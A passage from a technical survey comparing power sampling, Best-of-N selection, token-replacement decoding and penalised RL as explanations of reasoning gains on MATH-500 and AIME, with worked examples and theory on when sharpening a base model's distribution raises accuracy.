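*Sharpen Without Search*, by the Power-SMC team, concludes that the whole gain from using more candidates comes from discarding some of them while the model is still writing. The paper also appeared in October 2026 and does not respond to the critique. On 250 MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one candidate and 79.2% with 16. The team then graded every finished candidate and compared the share of the final weight on right answers with the share of candidates that were right. The two shares never differed by more than half a point in eleven measurements,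 so choosing a finished candidate by weight was no better than choosing one at random.

That conclusion fits the success of Best-of-N with resampling, but the test could hardly have produced any other result. By the end of a run, the surviving candidates are mostly close relatives. At least one was right on 82.4% of problems, so even perfect selection among them would have raised the sampler's accuracy by only 3.2 points. Likelihood may still be useful for ranking independently written answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, Best-of-N with per-token scoring beat low-temperature sampling by four points.

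### Training a model to match the power distribution

Testing whether a closer match to the power distribution would help requires a method that approximates it better than existing samplers do. Talwar and colleagues' method for this, Power-RLOO, fine-tunes the model with a small set of added parameters.

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of ten questions at temperature $1/\alpha$.
2. Each token gets a cost, $\log\pi_\theta-\alpha\log p$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $p$ the probability under the original.
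3. For each position in an answer, the method adds up the costs from there to the end and subtracts the average of the same sum over the other 31 answers. (This is the "leave-one-out" in the name.)
4. The update makes tokens with below-average cost more likely.

The average total cost of an answer is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)-\log Z_\alpha,$$

which is lowest when the trained model equals the power distribution. Sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ already does the token-level sharpening, so the added parameters have to learn only the correction for what follows each token. Training raised $\alpha$ through 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 steps at each value.

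Talwar and colleagues describe the trained model as far more faithful to the target than existing samplers. Its answers become likelier as $\alpha$ grows, as they should. But $\log Z_\alpha$ is unknown, so a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target but not how close it is. This form of the divergence also penalizes omissions only lightly. If the target were split equally between two solutions and the trained model produced only one of them, the divergence would be just $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

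Power-RLOO's accuracy results are mixed. It was the best method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.5 on GPQA. On Phi, it trailed Power-SMC by three points on MATH-500 and was no better than low-temperature sampling on GPQA. On the base model, it collapsed into very short answers. Talwar and colleagues write that per-token Best-of-N beat Power-RLOO on GPQA for every model, but their table shows Power-RLOO ahead for both models it could train. They conclude that matching the power distribution helps only when the model is already well suited to the task.

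Two usable models are too few to establish that rule. Each was trained with only one random seed, and the 4.5-point lead on GPQA amounts to nine questions. The limit on answer length, about half of Karan and Du's, puts any method that writes long answers at a disadvantage. No model had more than about seven billion parameters. The results show that a better approximation does not reliably raise accuracy, but how exact samples would score cannot be inferred from an imperfectly trained model.

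### Why the power distribution favours short answers

The collapse on the base model is the strongest evidence against the power distribution as a target, because it follows from the distribution's definition. Each token lowers a long solution's probability, and what remains is split among many wordings.

Suppose the base model writes a full solution 99.9% of the time and a bare guess, always in the same words, 0.1% of the time. The full solution has 20 points where two wordings are equally likely, so there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, full traces, each with probability about $9.5\times10^{-7}$. The bare guess is a single trace with probability 0.001, so it is about a thousand times as likely as any one of the full traces.

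| $\alpha$ | Bare guess, temperature $1/\alpha$ | Bare guess, power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 51% |
| 4 | $10^{-10}$% | over 99.999% |

Low-temperature sampling almost never produces the bare guess, while the power distribution ends up producing almost nothing else. The existing samplers avoid this collapse because they generate their candidates at low temperature, so they hardly ever have a bare guess to select. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, the lookahead method's answers on MATH-500 averaged 667 tokens, slightly more than the base model's 640. Power-RLOO has more chances to find short answers because it draws 64,000 answers at each exponent. In the example, about two of the answers in the first stage would be bare guesses, and training would strongly reinforce them.

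Talwar and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned Qwen model avoided the collapse because its earlier training had strongly shaped how long its answers were. PowerFlow, which trains towards the same distribution, needed an explicit length term to prevent a similar collapse.

*Sharpen Without Search* shows that training can succeed on base models too. The model being trained writes candidate answers, a frozen copy of the original model assigns them weights as in Power-SMC, and the model being trained learns from the weighted answers. On 200 MATH-500 problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at temperature 1/4 from 70.1% to 78.5%. Training with token-level sharpening alone gave 68.3%, so the gain came from selecting whole answers.

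However, the method does not target the exact power distribution. It keeps reducing the weight of finished candidates at the average rate of the unfinished ones, which removes the advantage that the power distribution gives to stopping early. Training also stopped well short of the nominal exponent. On a smaller model, the fitted exponent was at most 2.0 instead of 4. The method's success therefore supports moderate sharpening with a correction for length.

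Scoring by average log-probability per token is a simpler correction, but it can favour long answers instead. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that models give higher probability to tokens late in a response than to early ones. Suppose the first 100 tokens of an answer have an average log-probability of −0.5 and all later ones −0.1. A 100-token answer then totals −50 and a 500-token answer −90, so the short answer has the higher total. The averages are −0.5 and −0.18, so the long answer has the higher average. In Talwar and colleagues' MATH-500 results, scoring by the average beat scoring by the total by 4.6 points on the base model and 1.1 on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but did no better on Phi.

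### Where likelihood identifies good answers

If Talwar and colleagues are right, the measured gains on MATH-500 still stand, and the base model's likelihood can still help select better solutions there. But there is less reason to expect a more exact sampler to do better. Whether the gains extend to other tasks depends on how consistently right answers are likelier than wrong answers to the same question.

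Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether a model's more likely answers are more often correct, using six benchmarks and models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They drew 32 low-temperature answers to each question and computed the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness within the question. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH-500 had a positive average. The correlations tended to be higher on questions the model usually got right, where selecting among answers is least needed.

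Likelihood looks much more useful when answers to different questions are pooled, and Zenn and Geiping found that it then strongly predicted correctness on MATH-500. One likely reason is that models write more predictable answers to easier questions, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. In Karan and Du's likelihood plot, GRPO's answers have high likelihood per token under the base model, as do their sampler's to a slightly lesser extent. But the plot also pools questions, so it cannot show whether likelihood separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

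Zenn and Geiping also compared Best-of-N with Power-SMC and the lookahead method on Qwen3 models and found no consistent difference in accuracy across the benchmarks. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling on all of them. The power samplers did best on MATH-500, the benchmark that most of the evidence for them comes from.

The likelihood of a single trace is not always the best guide to a correct answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* reports results for a majority vote among 16 answers. On MATH-500, the vote scored 78.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three points ahead of the lookahead method and level with GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 67.0%, almost four points behind the lookahead method.

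## Replacing single tokens to locate what RL adds

The likelihood a base model assigns to an answer is often a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. RL trains the model further with feedback from a checker. To find out what this training adds, several groups had the RL model generate a few of an answer's tokens and the base model generate the rest. If those few tokens recover most of RL's accuracy, their positions show where in an answer the gain arises.

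### The replacement rule

Zhang and colleagues followed their test of power sampling with a decoder called RL-Replace. Both models read the same text, and the decoder picks each token as follows:

1. Find the token that each model considers most probable.
2. If the two tokens differ, write the RL model's.
3. If they are the same, sample from the base model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.
4. Add the new token to the text that both models read, and repeat.

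If the base model's most likely next token is "So" and the RL model's is "Wait", the decoder writes "Wait". If both models rank "the" first, but the base model gives it a 55% probability and the RL model 95%, the decoder samples from the base model and may write a different token.

The main test used Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem:

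| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| Same opening, base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| RL-Replace | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| RL model | 19.32 | 40.00 |

RL-Replace recovered 90.5% of the pass@1 gain (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%), although only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model. On MATH-500, it recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three model pairs.

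The 4% figure makes the result look more surprising than it is. RL-Replace keeps the base model's token only where both models have the same first choice, so at temperature 0 its output would be identical to greedy decoding from the RL model. The more informative findings are that the first choices differ so rarely, and that accuracy holds up when the remaining tokens are sampled from the base model, whose choices are more varied.

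In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran the temperature-0 version on MATH-500 and matched the RL model's score exactly for all four pairs, as the rule guarantees. In a more informative test, they inserted the RL model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, whether or not the models disagreed. This matched the RL model on one pair, came close on another and clearly improved the other two, with insertions at between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens.

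A replaced token can change everything the base model writes after it. On AIME, RL-Replace's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, only slightly shorter than the RL model's and almost twice as long as the base model's.

### How much the opening word contributes

All 1,920 of RL-Replace's AIME answers began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Forcing only this first word on the base model recovered 35% of the RL gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6).

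Some of that addition could come from taking a top token at uncertain positions instead of sampling. To check this, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening and used the base model's top token wherever the models disagreed. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points over the opening alone, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The remaining 3.7 points depend on the RL model's token choices.

The prompt's layout may partly explain why such an uninformative word helps so much. In 43% of answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing that layout instead of starting a solution.

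Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, trace the effect to the text the model learned from. To find good openings without reference answers, they took the 20 openings that a base model was most likely to produce, sampled 16 continuations of each on each of 30 problems, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed most with one another. For Qwen3-14B, the selected opening was "Alright" followed by a comma, which raised MATH-500 accuracy from 72% to 87%, about level with an RL version. For Olmo-3-7B, it was a paragraph break followed by "Okay", which raised accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL version. RL training increased the share of answers that began with these openings from 4% to 58% for Qwen and from 14% to 65% for Olmo.

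In a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces start with "Okay". To test whether this association causes the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated a shortened version of the training. When answers started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. So the base model had already learned to reason in a certain style after "okay", and RL made that word more likely.

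The opening explains nearly the whole gain in Wang and colleagues' experiments but only a third of it in Zhang and colleagues'. The strength of the RL models may account for much of this difference. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen version on the MATH problems, while Zhang and colleagues used a larger set of harder competition problems. The effect also depends on the base model, since Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

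### Why inserting "Wait" fails

The RL model in Zhang and colleagues' study writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, and the base model 0.3 times. If pausing to reconsider explained the later gains, a rule that inserts "Wait" might reproduce them. None of the rules they tried did:

| Rule applied to the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No rule | 10.00 |
| "Wait" in place of a section heading that follows a formula | 4.48 |
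| "Wait" whenever it is among the five likeliest tokens | 6.25 |
| "Wait" forced after an "Alright" opening | 0.26 |

Under the second of these rules, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Some may already have been going wrong, since the rule tended to fire repeatedly once it had started. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of inserting "Okay" also depended on timing. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo's MATH-500 accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it in any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to 23–30%.

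One AIME problem shows how the token "Wait" can lead to a correction. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The expression factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives one family of 51 pairs and another of 67. One RL-Replace answer had just added these to get 118. The base model's next choice was a new section heading, but the RL model's was "Wait". The text that followed, most of it sampled from the base model, checked whether the families overlapped, found that both contain (0, 0), and corrected the total to 117. The base model alone never reached 117 in 16 attempts, while RL-Replace did so in 10 and the RL model in 15.

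A solution can still be wrong after a token raises a valid doubt. On a geometry problem, the RL model's "Wait" led to the question of whether the diagonals of a rhombus had to lie along the axes. They did not have to, but the rest of the solution still relied on that assumption and reached the wrong answer.

Conspicuous words also account for only a small share of the RL model's changes. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Opening words, pause words and the prefix "Re" (as in "Re-examining") made up 2.6% of them. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and nobody has established which of those matter.

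### Replacement in both directions

Replacing tokens in the other direction tests whether the RL model depends on these choices. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-32B and two RL versions of it. They compared the models' next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and $\log 2$, its maximum, when they share no tokens. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, the more cautiously trained version, and at more than 83% for DAPO.

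They drew the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. After a fixed number of swaps, the original model finished the answer alone. The table gives the average number of tokens changed per answer on AIME 2024 and the effect on accuracy.

| RL version | RL tokens put into base answers | Accuracy | Base tokens put into RL answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
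| SimpleRL | 38 | 8.2 → over 25 | 29 | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| DAPO | 280 | 8.2 → over 44 | 173 | 44.8 → under 8.5 |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain is spread over many token choices. Reproducing or removing the stronger RL model's gain also took far more swaps. Many of the substituted tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, tested whether it matters which tokens are replaced. On six mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied some of the tokens in a 0.6-billion-parameter base model's answers. When it supplied about 4% of tokens, at the positions where the two models disagreed most, average accuracy rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. Supplying 25% of tokens at random positions gave only 26.4%, and supplying a similar number at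 the start of the answer gave 25.7%.

Sparse replacement cannot prove that the base model already had the ability, because even a few replaced tokens can bring in ability from the guide. In the same study, the small model reached 52.4% accuracy with about 13% of its tokens from the guide, well above the 43.4% of its own reasoning-trained version. The extra accuracy presumably came from the guide, which is a much larger model.

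### Accuracy without the usual loss of coverage

RL-Replace's most distinctive result is its coverage. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 answers per AIME problem from the base and RL models, and 256 from RL-Replace:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26 | 19.77 | 18.98 |
| 16 | 31.02 | 39.41 | 41.69 |
| 64 | 43.29 | 51.85 | 54.73 |
| 256 | 61.64 | 61.40 | 67.50 |

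At 256 attempts, the base model catches up with the RL model, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, while RL-Replace solves about seven more problems than either. RL-Replace leads the RL model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (95% interval −0.3 to 10.7). The lead over the base model is less certain because its interval includes zero. With Qwen3-8B, the base model scored 68.33% at 256 attempts, the RL model 66.82% and RL-Replace 72.50%.

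Zhang and colleagues also tested a mixture that chose one model to write each answer, using the RL model with probability 0.92 and the base model otherwise. The mixture had almost the same pass@1 as RL-Replace (19.00%), but at 256 attempts it solved 61.45% of problems, 6.05 points fewer than RL-Replace (interval 0.9 to 11.0). Changing the RL model's temperature from 0.6 lowered its coverage at 256 attempts, to 58.25% at temperature 0.4 and 59.10% at 0.8.

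Variety of guesses alone is unlikely to explain the difference in coverage between RL-Replace and the RL model, though lucky guesses could explain some of it. RL-Replace gives 8.8 distinct final answers among 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the RL model. But the base model gives 9.4 and still has lower coverage than RL-Replace.

The replacement rule may explain why accuracy can rise without an equal loss of diversity. RL training changes which token is most likely at some positions, and it can also raise the top token's probability at positions where that token stays the same. RL-Replace keeps only the first kind of change. Suppose a solution passes through ten positions where both models have the same top token, and the base model gives that token 70% probability while the RL model gives it 95%. The RL model will choose the top token at all ten positions 60% of the time, compared with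 3% for RL-Replace. Consistent with this, 16 answers from the RL model had 3.2 distinct openings on average (counting the first 300 characters), compared with 9.7 for RL-Replace and 15.6 for the base model.

This shows that most of the accuracy gain is possible without the full loss of diversity. It remains unclear whether the lost diversity caused the RL model's lower coverage, since RL-Replace differs from the RL model in other ways.

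RL-Replace still requires a trained RL model, and its decoder runs both that model and the base model at every step. Generating the 256 answers per problem took about 1,012 GPU hours. The comparison with the other models matches the number of attempts but not the amount of computation.

The base model's probabilities largely indicate where the RL model would differ, but not which token it would choose. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to find the 10% of positions where the two models' distributions differ most, using only features of the base model such as its entropy. Its AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 on AIME 2024 and 0.98 on AIME 2025. However, resampling at those positions with the power sampler brought no gain.

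### Evidence from inside the models

A related hypothesis is that the base model can already carry out operations such as checking a result or backtracking, and that RL teaches it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by changing the base model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of its tokens:

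1. A small neural network sorts sentences from the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories according to the model's activations.
2. For each category, training finds a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, makes the reasoning model's next token more likely.
3. The base model then writes an answer. Wherever the two models prefer different tokens, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the method adds the corresponding direction.

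For four RL-trained models, steering roughly 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gain over the base model on three mathematics benchmarks. It recovered far less for models trained to imitate a stronger model's traces. The paper reports an average of 11% for these, which matches its table only if a model trained by both methods is included; the four models trained only by imitation average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model to use operations it already has, while imitation adds new ones.

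Choosing the right operation appears to matter. In the control experiments, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% with a randomly chosen category, and below zero with random directions.

The method did worse than its average on harder tasks, recovering only 49% to 60% of the gain for the 7B and 32B models on the two sets of MATH problems. On the easy GSM8K problems, the 32B base model scored slightly lower than the 7B one (69.5% against 71.5%), so part of the gap there probably had little to do with reasoning. Training fits the directions to the reasoning model's own tokens, so they may contain some information that the base model lacked.

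*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, the November 2026 study mentioned at the start, tests whether RL changes how a model represents mistakes. It used 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct from steps 200 to 2,600 of RL training. The study planted arithmetic errors in correct GSM8K solutions, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the model's activations. For one type of error, a number that was too large by three, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout training. AUROC was similarly flat for two other types. A probe could distinguish early from late versions of the model at the final answer, with an AUROC of 0.93, but hardly at all during the reasoning steps.

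The study has no version of the model from before RL, so it would miss any change in the first 200 steps. Single-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.3 points over the period studied, which leaves little improvement to explain. Coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but on 128 problems that is a difference of three problems. Finally, RL could change how the model responds to errors, such as by writing "Wait" and checking, even if the errors remain equally detectable from the activations.

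### New ability or sharpened ability

Sharpening the distribution over whole traces can reverse the base model's token preferences, so RL's reversal of them doesn't show that it goes beyond sharpening. In the earlier two-token example, the base model was more likely to start with b, while the power distribution favored a because a's continuation was more predictable. Power sampling's failure to reproduce RL's gain on AIME is better evidence that likelihood isn't the full explanation, although an unconverged sampler could also fail for other reasons.

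The RL model mostly selects among tokens that are already plausible under the base model. Meng and colleagues found that, at positions with high divergence, the RL model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at those positions had a probability below 1% under the base model.

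Before RL training, a model can find each token of a solution plausible and still almost never sample the whole solution, because the token probabilities multiply. For the same reason, a long solution built from moderately reliable steps is rarely correct.

Most of the AIME problems do not seem to be such cases. The RL model solved no more of them than the base model in 256 attempts, so what it learned about choosing tokens mainly made it succeed more often. Judged by coverage, I would say RL sharpened an existing ability, although the rule for choosing tokens may be new.

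Learning such a rule may not require much data. Akgül and colleagues trained base models only at high-entropy positions, using a few hundred of the models' own answers to tens of problems, and matched or exceeded full RL on mathematics benchmarks. Their method doesn't use RL, but it does compare each answer with a reference solution, which is information that isn't available to a sampler working from the base model's probabilities.

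## What theory says about the limits of each method

A single formula gives the distributions that RL and power sampling would each produce if they worked perfectly.

### The optimum of penalised RL

Many RL methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single question, let $p(x)$ be the base model's probability of a trace $x$, $r(x)$ the trace's reward, $q$ the distribution of the model in training, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The objective is

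$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The divergence is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ under $q$, so the two terms combine into

$$J(q)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*),\qquad q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the last divergence depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$. The best possible model therefore gives each trace its base probability times $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, rescaled.

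If correct traces earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the correct mass rises from $P$ to

$$P^*=\frac{Pe^{1/\beta}}{Pe^{1/\beta}+1-P}.$$

The optimum raises the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, so it keeps all the base model's variety among correct traces. It also raises the total probability of correct traces on every problem where that total starts strictly between 0 and 1, so pass@k cannot fall at any $k$. The coverage losses in real RL models must therefore arise where training departs from this ideal. Training uses only a few samples per question and one set of parameters for all questions. Some recipes also drop the penalty, so a model that always writes the same correct trace scores as well as one that writes many different ones.

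### Likelihood as the reward

The same formula shows why RL can train towards the power distribution by using the base model's log-probability as the reward. With $r(x)=\log p(x)$, the optimum is proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{\log p(x)/\beta}=p(x)^{1+1/\beta},$$

which is the power distribution with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$. Talwar and colleagues use the reward $\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(x)$ instead, which gives the chosen $\alpha$ whatever the value of $\beta$.

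The choice of reward can change the result completely. Suppose a question has three possible traces and $\beta=1/3$, so that the likelihood reward gives $\alpha=4$:

| Trace | Base model | Optimum with a checker | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 6.9% | 94.0% |
| First correct trace | 30% | 69.8% | 5.9% |
| Second correct trace | 10% | 23.3% | 0.1% |

With the checker, the first correct trace stays three times as likely as the second. The power distribution makes it 81 times as likely as the second and puts almost all the probability on the wrong trace.

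Tomihari and Sato tested self-distillation by drawing power samples for 500 MATH training problems and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those samples. The fine-tuned model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 at temperature 1/4, compared with 71.4% for the power sampler and 68.3% for the original model at that temperature.

### When sharpening raises accuracy

Let $C(\alpha)$ be the sum of $p(x)^\alpha$ over correct traces and $W(\alpha)$ the same sum over wrong ones. The odds of a correct answer under the power distribution are $C(\alpha)/W(\alpha)$. Differentiating the logarithm of each sum gives the average log-probability of the traces in it, so

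$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\delta(\alpha),\qquad \frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha),$$

where $\delta(\alpha)$ is the mean log-probability of correct traces minus that of wrong ones. Both means are taken under the power distribution at the current $\alpha$. Sharpening raises the correct mass exactly when this gap is positive.

RL at its optimum adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of a correct trace on every question, however unlikely correct traces are. Sharpening adds the integral of $\delta$ from 1 to $\alpha$, which can be negative. Raising the probability of a correct trace from one in a million to one half requires adding 13.8 to the log-odds. RL could do this with $\beta=0.07$. Sharpening to $\alpha=4$ would need correct traces to be about 100 times as likely as wrong ones, on geometric average, as the exponent goes from 1 to 4.

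The gap also changes as the distribution sharpens. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, prove that its rate of change is the variance of log-probability among correct traces minus the variance among wrong ones. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the gap approaches the log-probability of the likeliest correct trace minus that of the likeliest wrong trace. Sharpening can therefore help at first and hurt later. In the earlier example with a correct trace at 5%, a wrong one at 30% and 65,000 rare wrong ones, the gap falls from +5.3 toward −1.8. The correct trace's probability peaks at 8.4% when $\alpha$ is about 1.23.

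Tomihari and Sato tested the condition on a model with random parameters. Power sampling raised the average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero. They also scored answers from the trained model with artificial rewards that correlated with likelihood to different degrees. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in proportion to the covariance between reward and likelihood, as the theory predicts.

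### Choosing the exponent for each question

The best exponent differs between questions because the gap does. Xiao and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler on 20 MATH-500 questions with exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with an exponent of 2 throughout than with the best exponent for each question, and 17 points lower with an exponent of 4. These differences are somewhat too large because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be above the true accuracy.

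Their method, Adaptive Power Sampling (APS), cannot compute $\delta$ without knowing which answers are correct. It uses agreement between answers as a substitute:

1. Draw four answers with Karan and Du's sampler, starting at $\alpha=4$.
2. For each answer $i$, compute $v_i$, the share of the other answers that reach the same result, and $z_i$, its log-probability standardised across the answers.
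3. Compute $g$, the average of $(v_i-\bar v)z_i$, which is positive when the answers that agree are also the likelier ones.
4. Change $\alpha$ to $\alpha+2g$, within the range from 1 to 8, and draw again.
5. Stop when the answers agree, when $g$ is close to zero, when the sampler accepts too few proposals, or when the budget of 12 answers runs out.
6. Spend any remaining budget at the last acceptable exponent and take a majority vote among the answers drawn at it.

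For example, suppose three answers agree and have log-probabilities of −40, −42 and −44, while a fourth disagrees and has −30. Then $g$ is −0.28, and $\alpha$ falls from 4 to 3.44. The substitute fails when the model is consistently wrong, because agreement then favours the wrong answer.

| MATH-500 accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling, $\alpha=4$ | 74.8 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
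| APS | 81.4 | 73.4 | 47.2 |
| RL version | 78.5 | 74.0 | 49.2 |

APS also beat the fixed exponent on HumanEval and GPQA for all three models. But it chooses its answer by a vote among 4 to 12, and Xiao and colleagues don't describe a vote for the methods they compare it with. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, a vote among 16 answers was already enough to match GRPO on the first model, though not on the second. APS still needs to be compared with a vote among 12 power samples at a fixed exponent, which would take about as much compute.

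The method adjusts the exponent only slightly at these settings. With four answers, $g$ cannot exceed 0.29 in size, and at most two updates take effect within the budget. The final exponent therefore lies between about 2.8 and 5.2, except when a low acceptance rate makes the method fall back to an exponent of 1. This range is narrow compared with the exponents in the 20-question test, so I suspect voting accounts for much of the improvement.

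### The cost of finding the likeliest trace

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies the extreme form of sharpening, in which a model learns to produce its most likely trace. In the paper, a model counts as sharpened if it gives that trace a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, where $\delta$ is a tolerance unrelated to the gap above. Finding the most likely trace is NP-hard in the worst case, so probably no efficient algorithm can always do it. But greedy decoding finds any trace that has more than half of the total probability, because each of its tokens must then have more than half of the probability at its step.

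The cost of sharpening depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[\frac{1}{p(x_{\max})}\right],$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the likeliest trace. This is the average number of samples needed to draw that trace once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only draw traces and read their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. Fine-tuning on the likeliest of $N$ answers nearly matches this bound if $N$ is around $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon$ and the model can represent the Best-of-N distribution.

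An RL version also needs the most likely trace to be more probable than every other by a fixed factor. With deliberate exploration, it can avoid the dependence on coverage if the models' structure is simple enough. For a softmax model that is linear in $d$ known features, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with $d$, even when $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ grows exponentially.

Long reasoning traces do not meet the coverage condition in any useful sense. If the most likely 600-token trace had a perplexity of 1.05, drawing it once would take about $5\times10^{12}$ samples. Huang and colleagues suggest that the coefficient may be small in practice, citing evidence that models often produce a good answer within many attempts. But that evidence concerns the total probability of good answers, not the probability of any single trace. They also prove versions of their results for traces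 that are close to the most likely one, and these versions need less coverage.

The theory leaves open whether the likeliest trace is correct. In the 2025 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues compared the likeliest of 50 sampled answers with greedy decoding, using seven models on six tasks. Choosing the likeliest answer raised accuracy in 24 of the 42 model-task combinations and lowered it in 18. On MATH, accuracy was 26% higher than with greedy decoding for Mistral-7B and 7% lower for Llama-3.2-3B. They attribute the losses to models whose likelihood was a poor guide to correctness and to the selection of short answers with too little reasoning. Their plots show correct answers with higher log-probabilities than wrong ones but, like Karan and Du's likelihood plot, they pool answers to different questions.

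### Whether RL can leave the base model's support

A distribution's support is the set of traces to which it gives nonzero probability. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) cites several studies which concluded that RL cannot produce responses outside the base model's support. This is true for the exact penalised optimum, because $q^*(x)$ is zero wherever $p(x)$ is zero.

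However, a language model gives almost every trace some probability, so this rules out very little. What matters is how far the optimum can raise a very small correct mass:

| Base model's correct mass | Base model, pass@1024 | Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 64.1% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 32.7% |

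If the base model answers correctly one time in a million and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy answers correctly 99.8% of the time. A test with 1,024 attempts would almost certainly have counted the problem as unsolvable for the base model. Xiao and colleagues used a penalty of 0.04 in their own GRPO runs, which allows even larger changes. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so the formula only roughly predicts its result.

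The main obstacle for reinforcement learning is finding a correct trace to reward. If the model produces a correct trace with a probability of one in a million, a group of 16 answers has a 0.0016% chance of containing one, so training would need about 62,500 groups on that question, on average, before the first success. Until then every advantage is zero, so the training signal doesn't move the model towards the optimum, even though one exists.

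Partial credit can make the search easier. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, the integer-pairs problem described earlier. Before training, the model answered correctly 3.9% of the time. Training with a reward for only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while also rewarding five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. At the starting rate, a group of 16 answers would include a correct one 47% of the time, so failure to find correct answers does not fully explain the weak result with the final-answer reward.

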